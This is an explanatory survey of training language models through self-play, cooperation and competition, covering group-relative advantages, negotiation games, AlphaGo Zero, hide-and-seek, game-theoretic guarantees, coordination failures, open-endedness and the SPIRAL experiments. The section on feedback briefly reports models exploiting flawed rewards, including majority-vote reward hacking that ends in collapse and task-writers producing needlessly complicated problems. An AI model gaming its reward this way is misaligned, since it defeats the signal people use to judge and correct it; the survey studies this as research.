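# Training language models together through cooperation and competition, and how much depends on designed frameworks

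## How language models are trained together and what designers fix in advance

Multi-agent training is a way of improving language models by having them interact. Several agents play games against each other, argue over an answer, divide up a job or set each other problems, and a training program adjusts the models based on the results. An agent here is one running copy of a language model with its own context (the text it can currently see). It can write text, call tools such as a search engine, or send messages to other agents. Agents on a team may run the same model or different ones.

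Researchers are interested in training language models together for two reasons. Game-playing programs reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, and many researchers would like language models to do the same. The worked solutions, expert labels and human ratings used in training are also expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) treats systems that generate their own training signal as one response to the shortage of such data. It sorts them into single models that refine themselves, pairs of agents that develop together, and larger groups that cooperate or compete.

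In all of these, people still choose the rules, define success and decide which agents can communicate before any agent starts. These decisions make up the framework. When a trained team does well, the cause could be the interaction, the framework or the extra computation that several agents use, and separating the three takes some care.

### Attempts, rewards and advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. If each token is treated as an action, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training on large amounts of text sets the initial probabilities, and reinforcement learning then changes them. The model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model gives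 each attempt a score called the reward. Training then makes small changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its probabilities) so that the choices in good attempts become more likely and those in bad attempts less likely.

The same score may be impressive on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so training uses the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than a baseline. An earlier and still common method estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization, which takes less computation because it doesn't need the second network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward across those attempts is the baseline.

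Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two of them reach the right answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the group mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

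- for each correct attempt, (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
- for each wrong attempt, (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

The eight advantages sum to zero, and each of the rare successes counts three times as much as each of the common failures. With six successes out of eight, a correct attempt gets +0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore needs tasks that it solves only some of the time, which is one reason an opponent of equal strength is attractive.

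Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it introduces biases, since a group whose scores barely differ has a small standard deviation and so gets large advantages. In a group of eight attempts, four scoring 0.50 and four scoring 0.52 receive advantages of −1 and +1, the same as four complete failures and four complete successes. This can make training unstable when rewards vary continuously, and *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

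In its simplest form, the method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a solution has nine correct steps and a mistake at the end, training makes all ten steps less likely. The correct steps become more likely only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successful ones. Teams have the same problem on a larger scale. A team reward gives every member the same score, whether it found the answer or contributed nothing. An individual reward distinguishes between them, but designers must then work out what each agent deserves credit for.

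*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied the group method to a single model with very little else added, so it is a useful baseline for training teams. The model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. Programs checked the final answers or ran the code against test cases, and a second reward of equal weight went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. A fixed prompt told the model to reason before answering, and it was given no worked examples at this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer. The model began to check its work and try alternatives, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

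### Playing against copies, and with them

In self-play, a model trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. The games supply the training data, and the other side improves as the model does. What the agents learn depends heavily on how their rewards relate. In a strictly competitive, or zero-sum, game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a cooperative game, everyone gets the same reward. Mixed-motive games lie in between, as in most bargaining, where each side wants more for itself but both lose if the deal collapses.

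Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, built all three from one negotiation game. Two players share a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for the items. They exchange messages, then each submits a private claim, and if the claims do not fit together both players score zero. Call the value of the first player's items to that player X, and the value of the second player's items to the second player Y. The first player's reward is X + λY, the second's is Y + λX, and λ is the only thing in the game's objective that changes. Take a division in which X is 6 and Y is 7:

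- With λ = 0 the game has mixed motives. The players receive 6 and 7.
- With λ = 1 it is cooperative. Both receive 13, so each has every reason to be frank about what the items are worth.
- With λ = −1 it is strictly competitive. The players receive −1 and +1, and the first would have done better to let the talks fail.

Liao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it on the dialogues that had scored above average. Playing with a copy, its mean score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in the mixed-motive game and from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative one. Its scores with human partners also rose, from 0.8 to 4.9 and from 4.6 to 11.6 respectively. In the strictly competitive version, the model became better at reaching agreements with its copies but did not improve against GPT-4.

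Much of this was basic competence at reaching a valid agreement. Only 6.8% of self-play games ended in one before training, compared with 96.4% afterwards in the mixed-motive version and 91.0% in the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics. But the experiment shows how much a single number set by the designers can matter, since the same model with the same rules learned something useful or brittle depending on λ.

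### Two results that raised expectations

The hopes for self-play come largely from board games. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, starting from completely random play (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). For each position, a neural network estimated move probabilities and who would win. A tree search used these estimates to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations per move, and usually found stronger moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

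Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, recounts how the successor AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with one architecture.

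Silver and colleagues qualify the phrase "without human knowledge." The designers gave the program the complete rules, including the legal moves and the scoring, a network shaped to the 19-by-19 board, the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original, and a search procedure. With search, the final program rated 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength, while the network alone, choosing its most probable move, rated 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. Much of the program's strength therefore depended on the search that people had designed, although they gave it no advice about how to play Go well. Go also has an exact winner and no hidden information. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly suited to zero-sum games of this kind, which few language tasks resemble.

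Two years later, the AI company OpenAI ran an experiment in which the surprises were easier to see. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The players were small neural networks that controlled simple bodies and did not use language. The hiders earned +1 as a team when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

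At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders moved boxes together and locked them in place to make forts. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to push ramps up to the forts and climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders dragged the ramps away and locked them before building. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but at around 380 million episodes the seekers found that they could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort, because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

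The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues is probably the best-known case of competition generating its own sequence of challenges, but it depended on the designers more than it seems to. All six strategies appeared when the walls and starting positions varied at random. Without walls, the full-sized teams got through only four stages, and one hider facing one seeker got through two. During training, a second network that could see the whole environment judged how well each agent was doing. When the researchers limited this network to what the agent itself could see, learning stalled at ramp use on the same computing budget. Transfer to tasks outside the training was modest. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did somewhat better than both comparison groups on three of five new tests and no better on the other two.

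### The layers of a framework

Listing what the designers contributed changes how both results look, and the same kind of list can be made for language models. The negotiation game that Liao and colleagues used is small enough for every layer of its design to be visible.

| Layer | What designers settle | In the negotiation game |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and rules | What exists, which moves are legal, when an episode ends | Five to seven objects, private values, an abort after five errors in a row |
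| Reward | What earns a score, and who receives it | X + λY for the first player, Y + λX for the second |
| Roles | Which agent does which job | Two players with the same job |
| Turn order and message channels | Who may act when, and who sees what | Open messages, then one private claim each |
| Prompts | The instructions each agent reads | The rules and the details of the current game |
| Example runs | Demonstrations supplied before learning starts | None in the main experiments |

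The layers that organise agents while they run (roles, workflow, prompts and message routes) form the scaffold. People usually mean the scaffold when they speak of designing a team, but the other layers can matter just as much. In a side experiment, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on example games that GPT-4 had played before starting self-play. The fine-tuned model scored 11.3 when cooperating with a copy of itself, close to the 12.1 that GPT-3.5 had reached after ten rounds of self-play without the examples. Self-play after the fine-tuning barely changed the score. A report that mentioned only the self-play rounds would have credited them with gains that came from the examples.

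Designers also restore parts of the framework they had removed when training without them gives awkward results. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of example responses and a reward for staying in one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek-AI accepted in return for readable text.

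A system can learn one part while its designers fix the rest. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both sides of a game, with prompts specifying which side to play. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains only the agent that searches for documents and freezes the model that answers the question. Designers can also leave the models unchanged and search for a better arrangement of roles and messages. Terms like "self-organising" or "self-improving" do not specify which of these happened, and a team that learns who should do what may still depend on a fixed list of roles and a fixed rule for merging answers.

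The word "emergent" also needs caution, and here it means behaviour that was not specified by the reward, the prompt or the example runs. Box surfing is emergent in this sense, although the designers' physics made it possible. The prompt and the format reward both specified R1-Zero's habit of reasoning before it answered, so that habit is not emergent. The growth in the length of its responses and its frequent use of "wait" are better candidates, because nothing in the framework specified them. Another candidate is a smaller effect in the negotiation game, where dialogues grew longer under the cooperative reward and shorter under the mixed-motive one.

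To check whether a language model's behavior emerged from training, researchers need to examine every layer of the framework and also test the model as it was before that training. The hide-and-seek agents had no earlier experience to draw on, but a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about committees, managers, debates and markets. If it starts to delegate work, it may be repeating a pattern from that writing. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which even spurious rewards improved certain models' performance in mathematics, apparently by activating reasoning patterns the models had already acquired.

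### Three rival answers

Researchers disagree about where the benefit of a team of models comes from. One view is that it comes from well-designed organisation, because people know a fair amount about splitting, checking and merging work, and models do better inside a structure that uses this knowledge. Another is that organisation should be learned, because no designer can guess the right structure for every task, and AlphaGo Zero did better without learning from human games.

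Interaction between models may add little beyond what one model would gain from more attempts. Taking the most common answer among 16 independent attempts raised R1-Zero's score on the competition problems from 77.9% to 86.7%. A team of models therefore has to beat this kind of baseline, using the same number of tokens or attempts, before its gains can be attributed to interaction.

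## What theory predicts for competition, cooperation and open-ended learning

Game theory gives a firm guarantee for training an agent against copies of itself in one setting, the two-player zero-sum game. For agents that share a goal, it mainly helps explain how the same training can go wrong, and why some tasks become easier with more agents while others become harder.

### The guarantee for zero-sum games

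In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value. One player can guarantee at least this amount on average, and the opponent can prevent that player from averaging more. Both may need to choose their actions at random, with the right probabilities. Two strategies that achieve these guarantees form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

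In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value is 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick each action a third of the time. If a player instead picks rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always picks paper gains 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round on average. A model that learned the equilibrium strategy would not lose on average to any opponent, including kinds it never saw in training.

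Players can approach an equilibrium simply by playing, if they learn in the right way. A player's regret after T rounds is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the player did earn. Under a no-regret method, regret per round falls toward zero. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, measure the distance from equilibrium by the total gap, which is the amount each player could gain by switching to its best reply, added up over the players. For the players' average strategies over T rounds of a zero-sum game, they prove that

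total gap = (regret of player 1 + regret of player 2) / T

Adding the two regrets cancels the payoffs the players actually received, because one side's gain is the other's loss. This leaves how much each player could have earned with one fixed action against the other's record, and dividing by T turns that record into an average. Good methods keep regret to roughly the square root of T even against a hostile opponent, so a hundred times as many rounds make the gap about ten times smaller.

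The guarantee covers the average strategy, and the current strategy can behave quite differently. Suppose two copies of a learner play rock-paper-scissors, and each chooses the best reply to the other's previous move. Both start with rock, so both then play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and they tie every round. After 300 rounds, each copy has played every action 100 times, so its average strategy is exactly one third each. Both play rock again in round 301. Always playing paper would by then have earned 101 − 100 = 1, so each copy has a regret of 1 and the total gap for the average strategies is 2/301, or about 0.007. But in any single round, each copy could gain 1 by switching to the winning reply, so the gap for the current strategies stays at 2 forever. An outsider who noticed the cycle would win every round.

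This learning rule reaches the right average only because the copies move in step. Replying to the opponent's whole history is safer. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play under that rule always approaches equilibrium in finite zero-sum games. But better rules do not necessarily stop the cycling. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method, makes an action more likely the better it has performed so far. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) notes that the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors can repel players who learn this way.

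A training run usually delivers its last model, so this is a practical problem. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a theoretical study of self-play for language models, lists as a limitation that its convergence proof covers the average of the models, while practitioners use the final one. Cai and colleagues note that counting the most recent round twice can make the current strategy converge too, although sometimes arbitrarily slowly. Their own procedure turns a method whose average strategy converges into one whose last strategy does, provided that payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. Payoffs are linear in the action probabilities of a small payoff table but not in the weights of a language model, and averaging the weights of successive models does not average their behaviour. Designers can get closer to the average behaviour by keeping old versions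 of the model and drawing one at random for each game.

Self-play cycles more in some games than in others. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every player has a rating and the difference between two players' ratings determines how they fare against each other. If each new version beats the last, it then also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player that beats some opponents loses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the symmetric zero-sum games they study split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker. The paper's remedy is to train new agents against a weighted mixture of a whole population. This greatly outperformed plain self-play in two games about allocating limited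 resources.

### Why copies can fail with new partners

In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes cannot hurt a player who follows an equilibrium strategy, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the AI player picks a branch where it expects 3 points against a sensible opponent, and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative one, it picks a branch where it expects 8 points with a sensible partner, but when the human errs, both get 1, the worst possible result.

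Teams can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, each player can take its strategy from a different one and both still receive the value of the game. Cooperative games lack this property, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two players each choose one of ten levers, and both earn 1 point if their choices match. Copies of an agent that train together settle on one lever and score 1 every time. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different lever, and the average score across many such pairings is only 0.1.

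If one of the ten levers instead gives a reward of only 0.9, self-play learns to avoid it, since copies can get a higher reward by matching on another lever. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both can single out. If they try to match on one of the other nine, their expected reward is only 1/9, or about 0.11. Self-play therefore trains agents to avoid the lever they should choose with a stranger.

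Hu and colleagues propose other-play, a variant of self-play that randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training, which prevents the copies from relying on arbitrary labels. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange limited hints. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partner, but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard the first card" and its partner took it to mean "play the second card."

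Other-play raised the score with unfamiliar agents to 15.32. Teaching the agents to predict which cards were playable raised the score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. In a small trial with 20 people from a board game club as partners, the best other-play agent averaged 15.75 and a strong self-play agent averaged 9.15. The improvement depended on the designers specifying that the card colours were interchangeable. Other-play can still leave several equally good policies, so *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

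Training with a varied group of copies may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. Agents trained by self-play, or within a population of other agents, did very well with the partners they had trained with. When paired with a model of human play, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. An agent that had trained with such an imitator did much better. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

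These agents shared no language with their partners, whereas language models start with many human conventions. In the negotiation game described earlier, the cooperative model scored almost as well with people as with its copy, so it had evidently not developed a private code. The risk of a private code is probably greatest when long training rewards shorthand that only the copies need to understand.

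The equilibrium guarantee also depends mathematically on payoffs summing to zero. Otherwise, they do not cancel in the calculation of the total gap, and low regret need not bring average play to a Nash equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors where the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1 and both get nothing for a tie. In that game, players who reply to each other's whole history can cycle indefinitely, and even their averages never settle. Mixed-motive training therefore has no general guarantee of stability. In purely cooperative games, a stable outcome can still be poor. Two players who both choose the 0.9 lever are in equilibrium, although they could earn more by moving together.

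### When more agents help

For teams, the number of agents matters as well as their rewards. *s3: Simple Scaling of Swarms via Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of task in which changing the number of agents has opposite effects.

In a search task, any agent can find the answer alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

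P(search) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In a pooling task, each agent holds one piece of private information and somebody must collect all of it. A given recipient needs N − 1 successful transfers, where a transfer includes sending the message, reading it and recording it correctly. If each succeeds independently with probability q, the recipient gets everything with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents could be the one who does. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

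P(pooling) ≤ min(1, N × q^(N−1))

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.7, the formulas give:

| Agents | Search succeeds | A given recipient gets everything | Upper bound on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

For four agents, the bound is 4 × 0.343 = 1.37, which is capped at 1 and so places no limit on the probability of success. If the recipients also succeeded or failed independently of one another, that probability would be about 0.81. With sixteen agents, the bound falls to 0.08, so the chance of failure is at least 92% unless communication improves. For a given recipient to have a 90% chance of getting everything, each transfer must succeed about 96.5% of the time with four agents and 99.3% with sixteen.

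Both formulas assume independence, which real agents often violate. Copies of one model, for example, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 0.3, as in the table, but sixteen attempts solve only about half of the problems rather than the 99.7% expected under independence. The search formula also counts a success if any attempt is right, so in practice there must be a way to recognise the right answer.

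Pooling can turn out better or worse than the formula implies. If one agent never sends its piece, every other agent fails, and only the silent agent can still collect everything. Sending each message twice raises q from 0.7 to 0.91 if the two tries are independent, and with sixteen agents, a given recipient's chance of collecting every piece then rises from 0.5% to about 24%. But this uses more tokens and fills more of each agent's context. Even if each agent broadcasts only once, four agents need 12 deliveries and sixteen need 240. Jha and colleagues add that under a team reward, each agent accounts for a smaller share of the result as the team grows, so the training signal becomes noisier.

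The two formulas also imply different tests of a team. In search, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds approaches certainty as attempts are added, so a communicating team has to beat that baseline by avoiding repeated work or sharing useful discoveries. In pooling, independent attempts cannot succeed, so a large advantage over them may show only that the agents exchanged the information. A single model given all the information from the start is the fairer comparison, when that is possible.

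### The case against designed structure

Neither formula covers who should decide how the agents search or share. The best-known argument for leaving such decisions to training is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. He observes that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. This helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that use more computing power, notably search and learning. In 1997 a program based on deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go two decades later, and Sutton describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

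Sutton names "multiple agents" among the things whose complexity designers should not try to build in. He argues that they should build in only the methods that let a system discover such structure. Applied to teams of language models, his argument suggests that fixed managers, specialists and debate rounds will eventually perform worse than whatever organisation the agents learn.

Sutton argues from history and gives no theorem for when a learned method will overtake a designed one. He agrees that human knowledge helps at first, so a designed team that wins today is no evidence against his claim, which makes the claim hard to test in one experiment. The successes also involved more design than they first seem to. Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in, but AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of the Go board, and other-play depends on symmetries its designers supply. His examples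 also had targets that people could check, such as a won game or a correct transcript, while much of what people ask language models to do has none.

### What would make learning open-ended

Sutton's hope is for systems that go on discovering things, which researchers call open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it from the viewpoint of an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of items, such as designs, proofs or successive versions of an agent. The observer tries to predict later items from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if it meets both of these conditions:

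- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: for any T and any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history always makes an item easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television showing random noise to explain why novelty and learnability are both necessary. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, and then nothing is new. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, there is always novelty, but the sequence is not learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. Endless activity between agents is not enough either, since the moves of the rock-paper-scissors copies are completely predictable after one or two cycles.

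Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended because it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, though only within Go. Another of their cases is AdA, an agent that learned across 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the richness of the task space and the size of the network were limited. A designed environment can thus produce far more than its designers foresaw and still eventually stop producing novelty. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset.

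Whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition depends on which observer and which measure of prediction error people choose. The same aircraft designs may baffle a mouse, teach an engineering student and bore a superintelligent alien, so a system could be open-ended for one observer and useless to another. The measure of prediction error determines which features count as interesting. The definition also does not guarantee that the system's discoveries will be correct or valuable.

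### Why feedback remains a designed part

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks when a closed system, such as a group of models that trains only on its own output, can keep improving by the standards of an outside observer. He gives three conditions. The system needs feedback that is informative and stays aligned with what the observer wants. It needs broad enough coverage of experience that it does not narrow to a few habits. It also needs enough scale, meaning capacity and computing power. Schaul expects scale to be a temporary constraint if computing power keeps growing, but he treats the other two as limits in principle.

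Coverage can fail even when agents produce unlimited text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites work in which long conversations between language models drifted toward the same few patterns whatever the starting topic. Schaul suggests playing many different games to generate varied experience, which may help.

Feedback is harder, because a closed system by definition excludes the observer's judgement. The agent has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function or a critic, that designers set at the start. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that earns a low reward, but it cannot correct the reward itself. If the stand-in has a flaw, the agent will tend to exploit it as training continues. Human ratings would keep the feedback closer to what people want, but collecting them opens the system. A reward model trained on old ratings can be part of the closed system, but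 the agents may learn to exploit its errors.

A model can be trained by majority vote, which rewards each answer that matches the most common one among its attempts. If 35% of the attempts at a question are right and 45% share one mistake, this reward makes the mistake more common. The model could also earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which majority-vote rewards first raised performance but led to reward hacking and sudden collapse after prolonged training. It also describes a proof, under one mathematical model of self-improvement, that the verifier's fidelity limits how far a language model can improve. Adding agents does not remove this limit if the same flawed judge scores them all. The limit also applies to models that write their own tasks. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*,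 Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute learning plateaus to task-writing models that exploit their reward by producing needlessly complicated problems.

Schaul's example of a closed system works because its proofs can be checked exactly. An agent writes mathematical statements and proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs. The agent earns +1 for each new proof of a statement in a fixed collection. It may also invent lemmas, store them and build on them, while the outside observer waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2024. The agent decides which lemmas to invent, but people chose the collection, the reward and the checker. Schaul also notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of providing feedback.

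For language in general, Schaul proposes many narrow games, each with rules and a score, instead of one universal judge. A "meta-critic" would decide which games are worth playing, and could do so after seeing their results. This is easier than judging every sentence, but something still has to decide whether a game made the agent better in the sense the observer cares about.

Supporters of learned organisation can accept all this, because a designed goal may still leave the means open. The scoring rules of Go, for example, do not determine which opening to play. Liu and colleagues supply the rules and the win signal of their language games and let the models learn how to reason through training. Jha and colleagues give every agent the same team reward and a way to send messages, but do not assign a leader, roles or turn order, so a hierarchy can form if it helps the team succeed. How open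 the means stay in practice depends on the rest of the framework, since a prompt or a set of example runs can suggest a form of organisation that the reward does not specify.

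## Experiments in which models learn by playing games against each other

The equilibrium guarantees are about how well an agent learns to play one particular game, but most researchers who train language models this way care little about the game itself. They hope that a model that practises poker or negotiation against copies of itself will also get better at mathematics, or at working with other agents. Game theory doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from experiments, most of which use small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

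In an early attempt in 2024, Cheng and colleagues trained models on Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which one player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it unknowingly, while the other tries to guess it. The training improved reasoning, but Liu and colleagues point out that it used only this one game and updated the model offline, from games already played. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, suggest that the training merely activated abilities already latent in the pre-trained model. The negotiation experiment by Liao and colleagues, which used the game Deal or No Deal, raised a similar doubt, because much of the improvement came from learning to reach a valid agreement at all.

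### One model in both seats

Liu and colleagues' SPIRAL system continuously updates the model while it plays three short games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade five kinds of resource that they value differently. Trades can benefit both players, but SPIRAL treats the result as a win for one and a loss for the other.

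Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks a game and sets it up.
2. The model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning and then a move on each turn.
3. When the game ends, the winner's seat gets +1 and the loser's gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. There is no reward before the end.
4. The program calculates an advantage for each seat and adjusts the weights.

A full run took 400 steps with 128 samples each, or about 25 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for the 4-billion-parameter model.

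The fourth step is difficult because the first seat has an advantage. By the end of training, the player who moved first won about 62% of the self-play games. If the program used the raw rewards, it would on balance reinforce whatever the model wrote in the first seat and discourage whatever it wrote in the second, regardless of quality. A single baseline for both seats would not help, because the two rewards in a game always sum to zero and therefore average zero.

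Liu and colleagues' solution is role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a separate running average b for each game G and each seat p. After a game in which seat p receives reward R, the program computes

b(G, p) ← α × b(G, p) + (1 − α) × R

A = R − b(G, p)

where A is the advantage and α is 0.95, so each new game moves the average by only 5% of the difference. If the first player wins 62% of games and loses 38%, the average settles near 0.24 for the first seat and −0.24 for the second. The advantages are then:

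- in the first seat, 0.76 for a win and −1.24 for a loss
- in the second seat, 1.24 for a win and −0.76 for a loss

The model gets less credit for winning from the better seat, and the advantages in each seat average out to zero.

Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Somewhere between 100 and 200 steps into training, its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it would answer a poker hand with just "bet". Its math score fell from 35% to 12% at about the same time. With the separate averages, responses stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to erratic updates, which became very small once the model had settled into short answers.

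### Transfer from games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks that had nothing to do with the games. Six were sets of mathematics problems, and the other two were GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The average scores, in percent, were:

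| Starting model | Before | Fine-tuned on expert games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The claimed gain of "up to 10%" is about ten percentage points, and it occurred in two Qwen base models, which had been pre-trained but not instruction-tuned. Doubling the number of expert games to about 52,000 did not raise the 4B model's score of 39.7. Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment on that model with three random seeds and got 44.5 ± 0.5 for SPIRAL against 39.6 ± 0.4 for training on expert games, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

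The choice of opponent strongly affected the results. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on Kuhn poker alone, self-play raised its average from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against a fixed opponent instead gave an average of 33.4 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 with Mistral Small 3. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model learns to exploit a fixed opponent's weaknesses, whereas a copy of itself keeps getting harder to beat. This fits the win rate against Gemini, which rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, the model won about 51% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier throughout the run. But the figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that a model losing every game has almost nothing to learn from until it wins occasionally.

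Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base alone, without an opponent, on a standard set of mathematics problems with known answers. It averaged 46.0, a little more than the 44.5 it averaged with SPIRAL. Applying SPIRAL after the mathematics training raised the average slightly, to about 48. For this model, then, self-play worked about as well as training on mathematics problems, with the advantage of needing no problems or answers.

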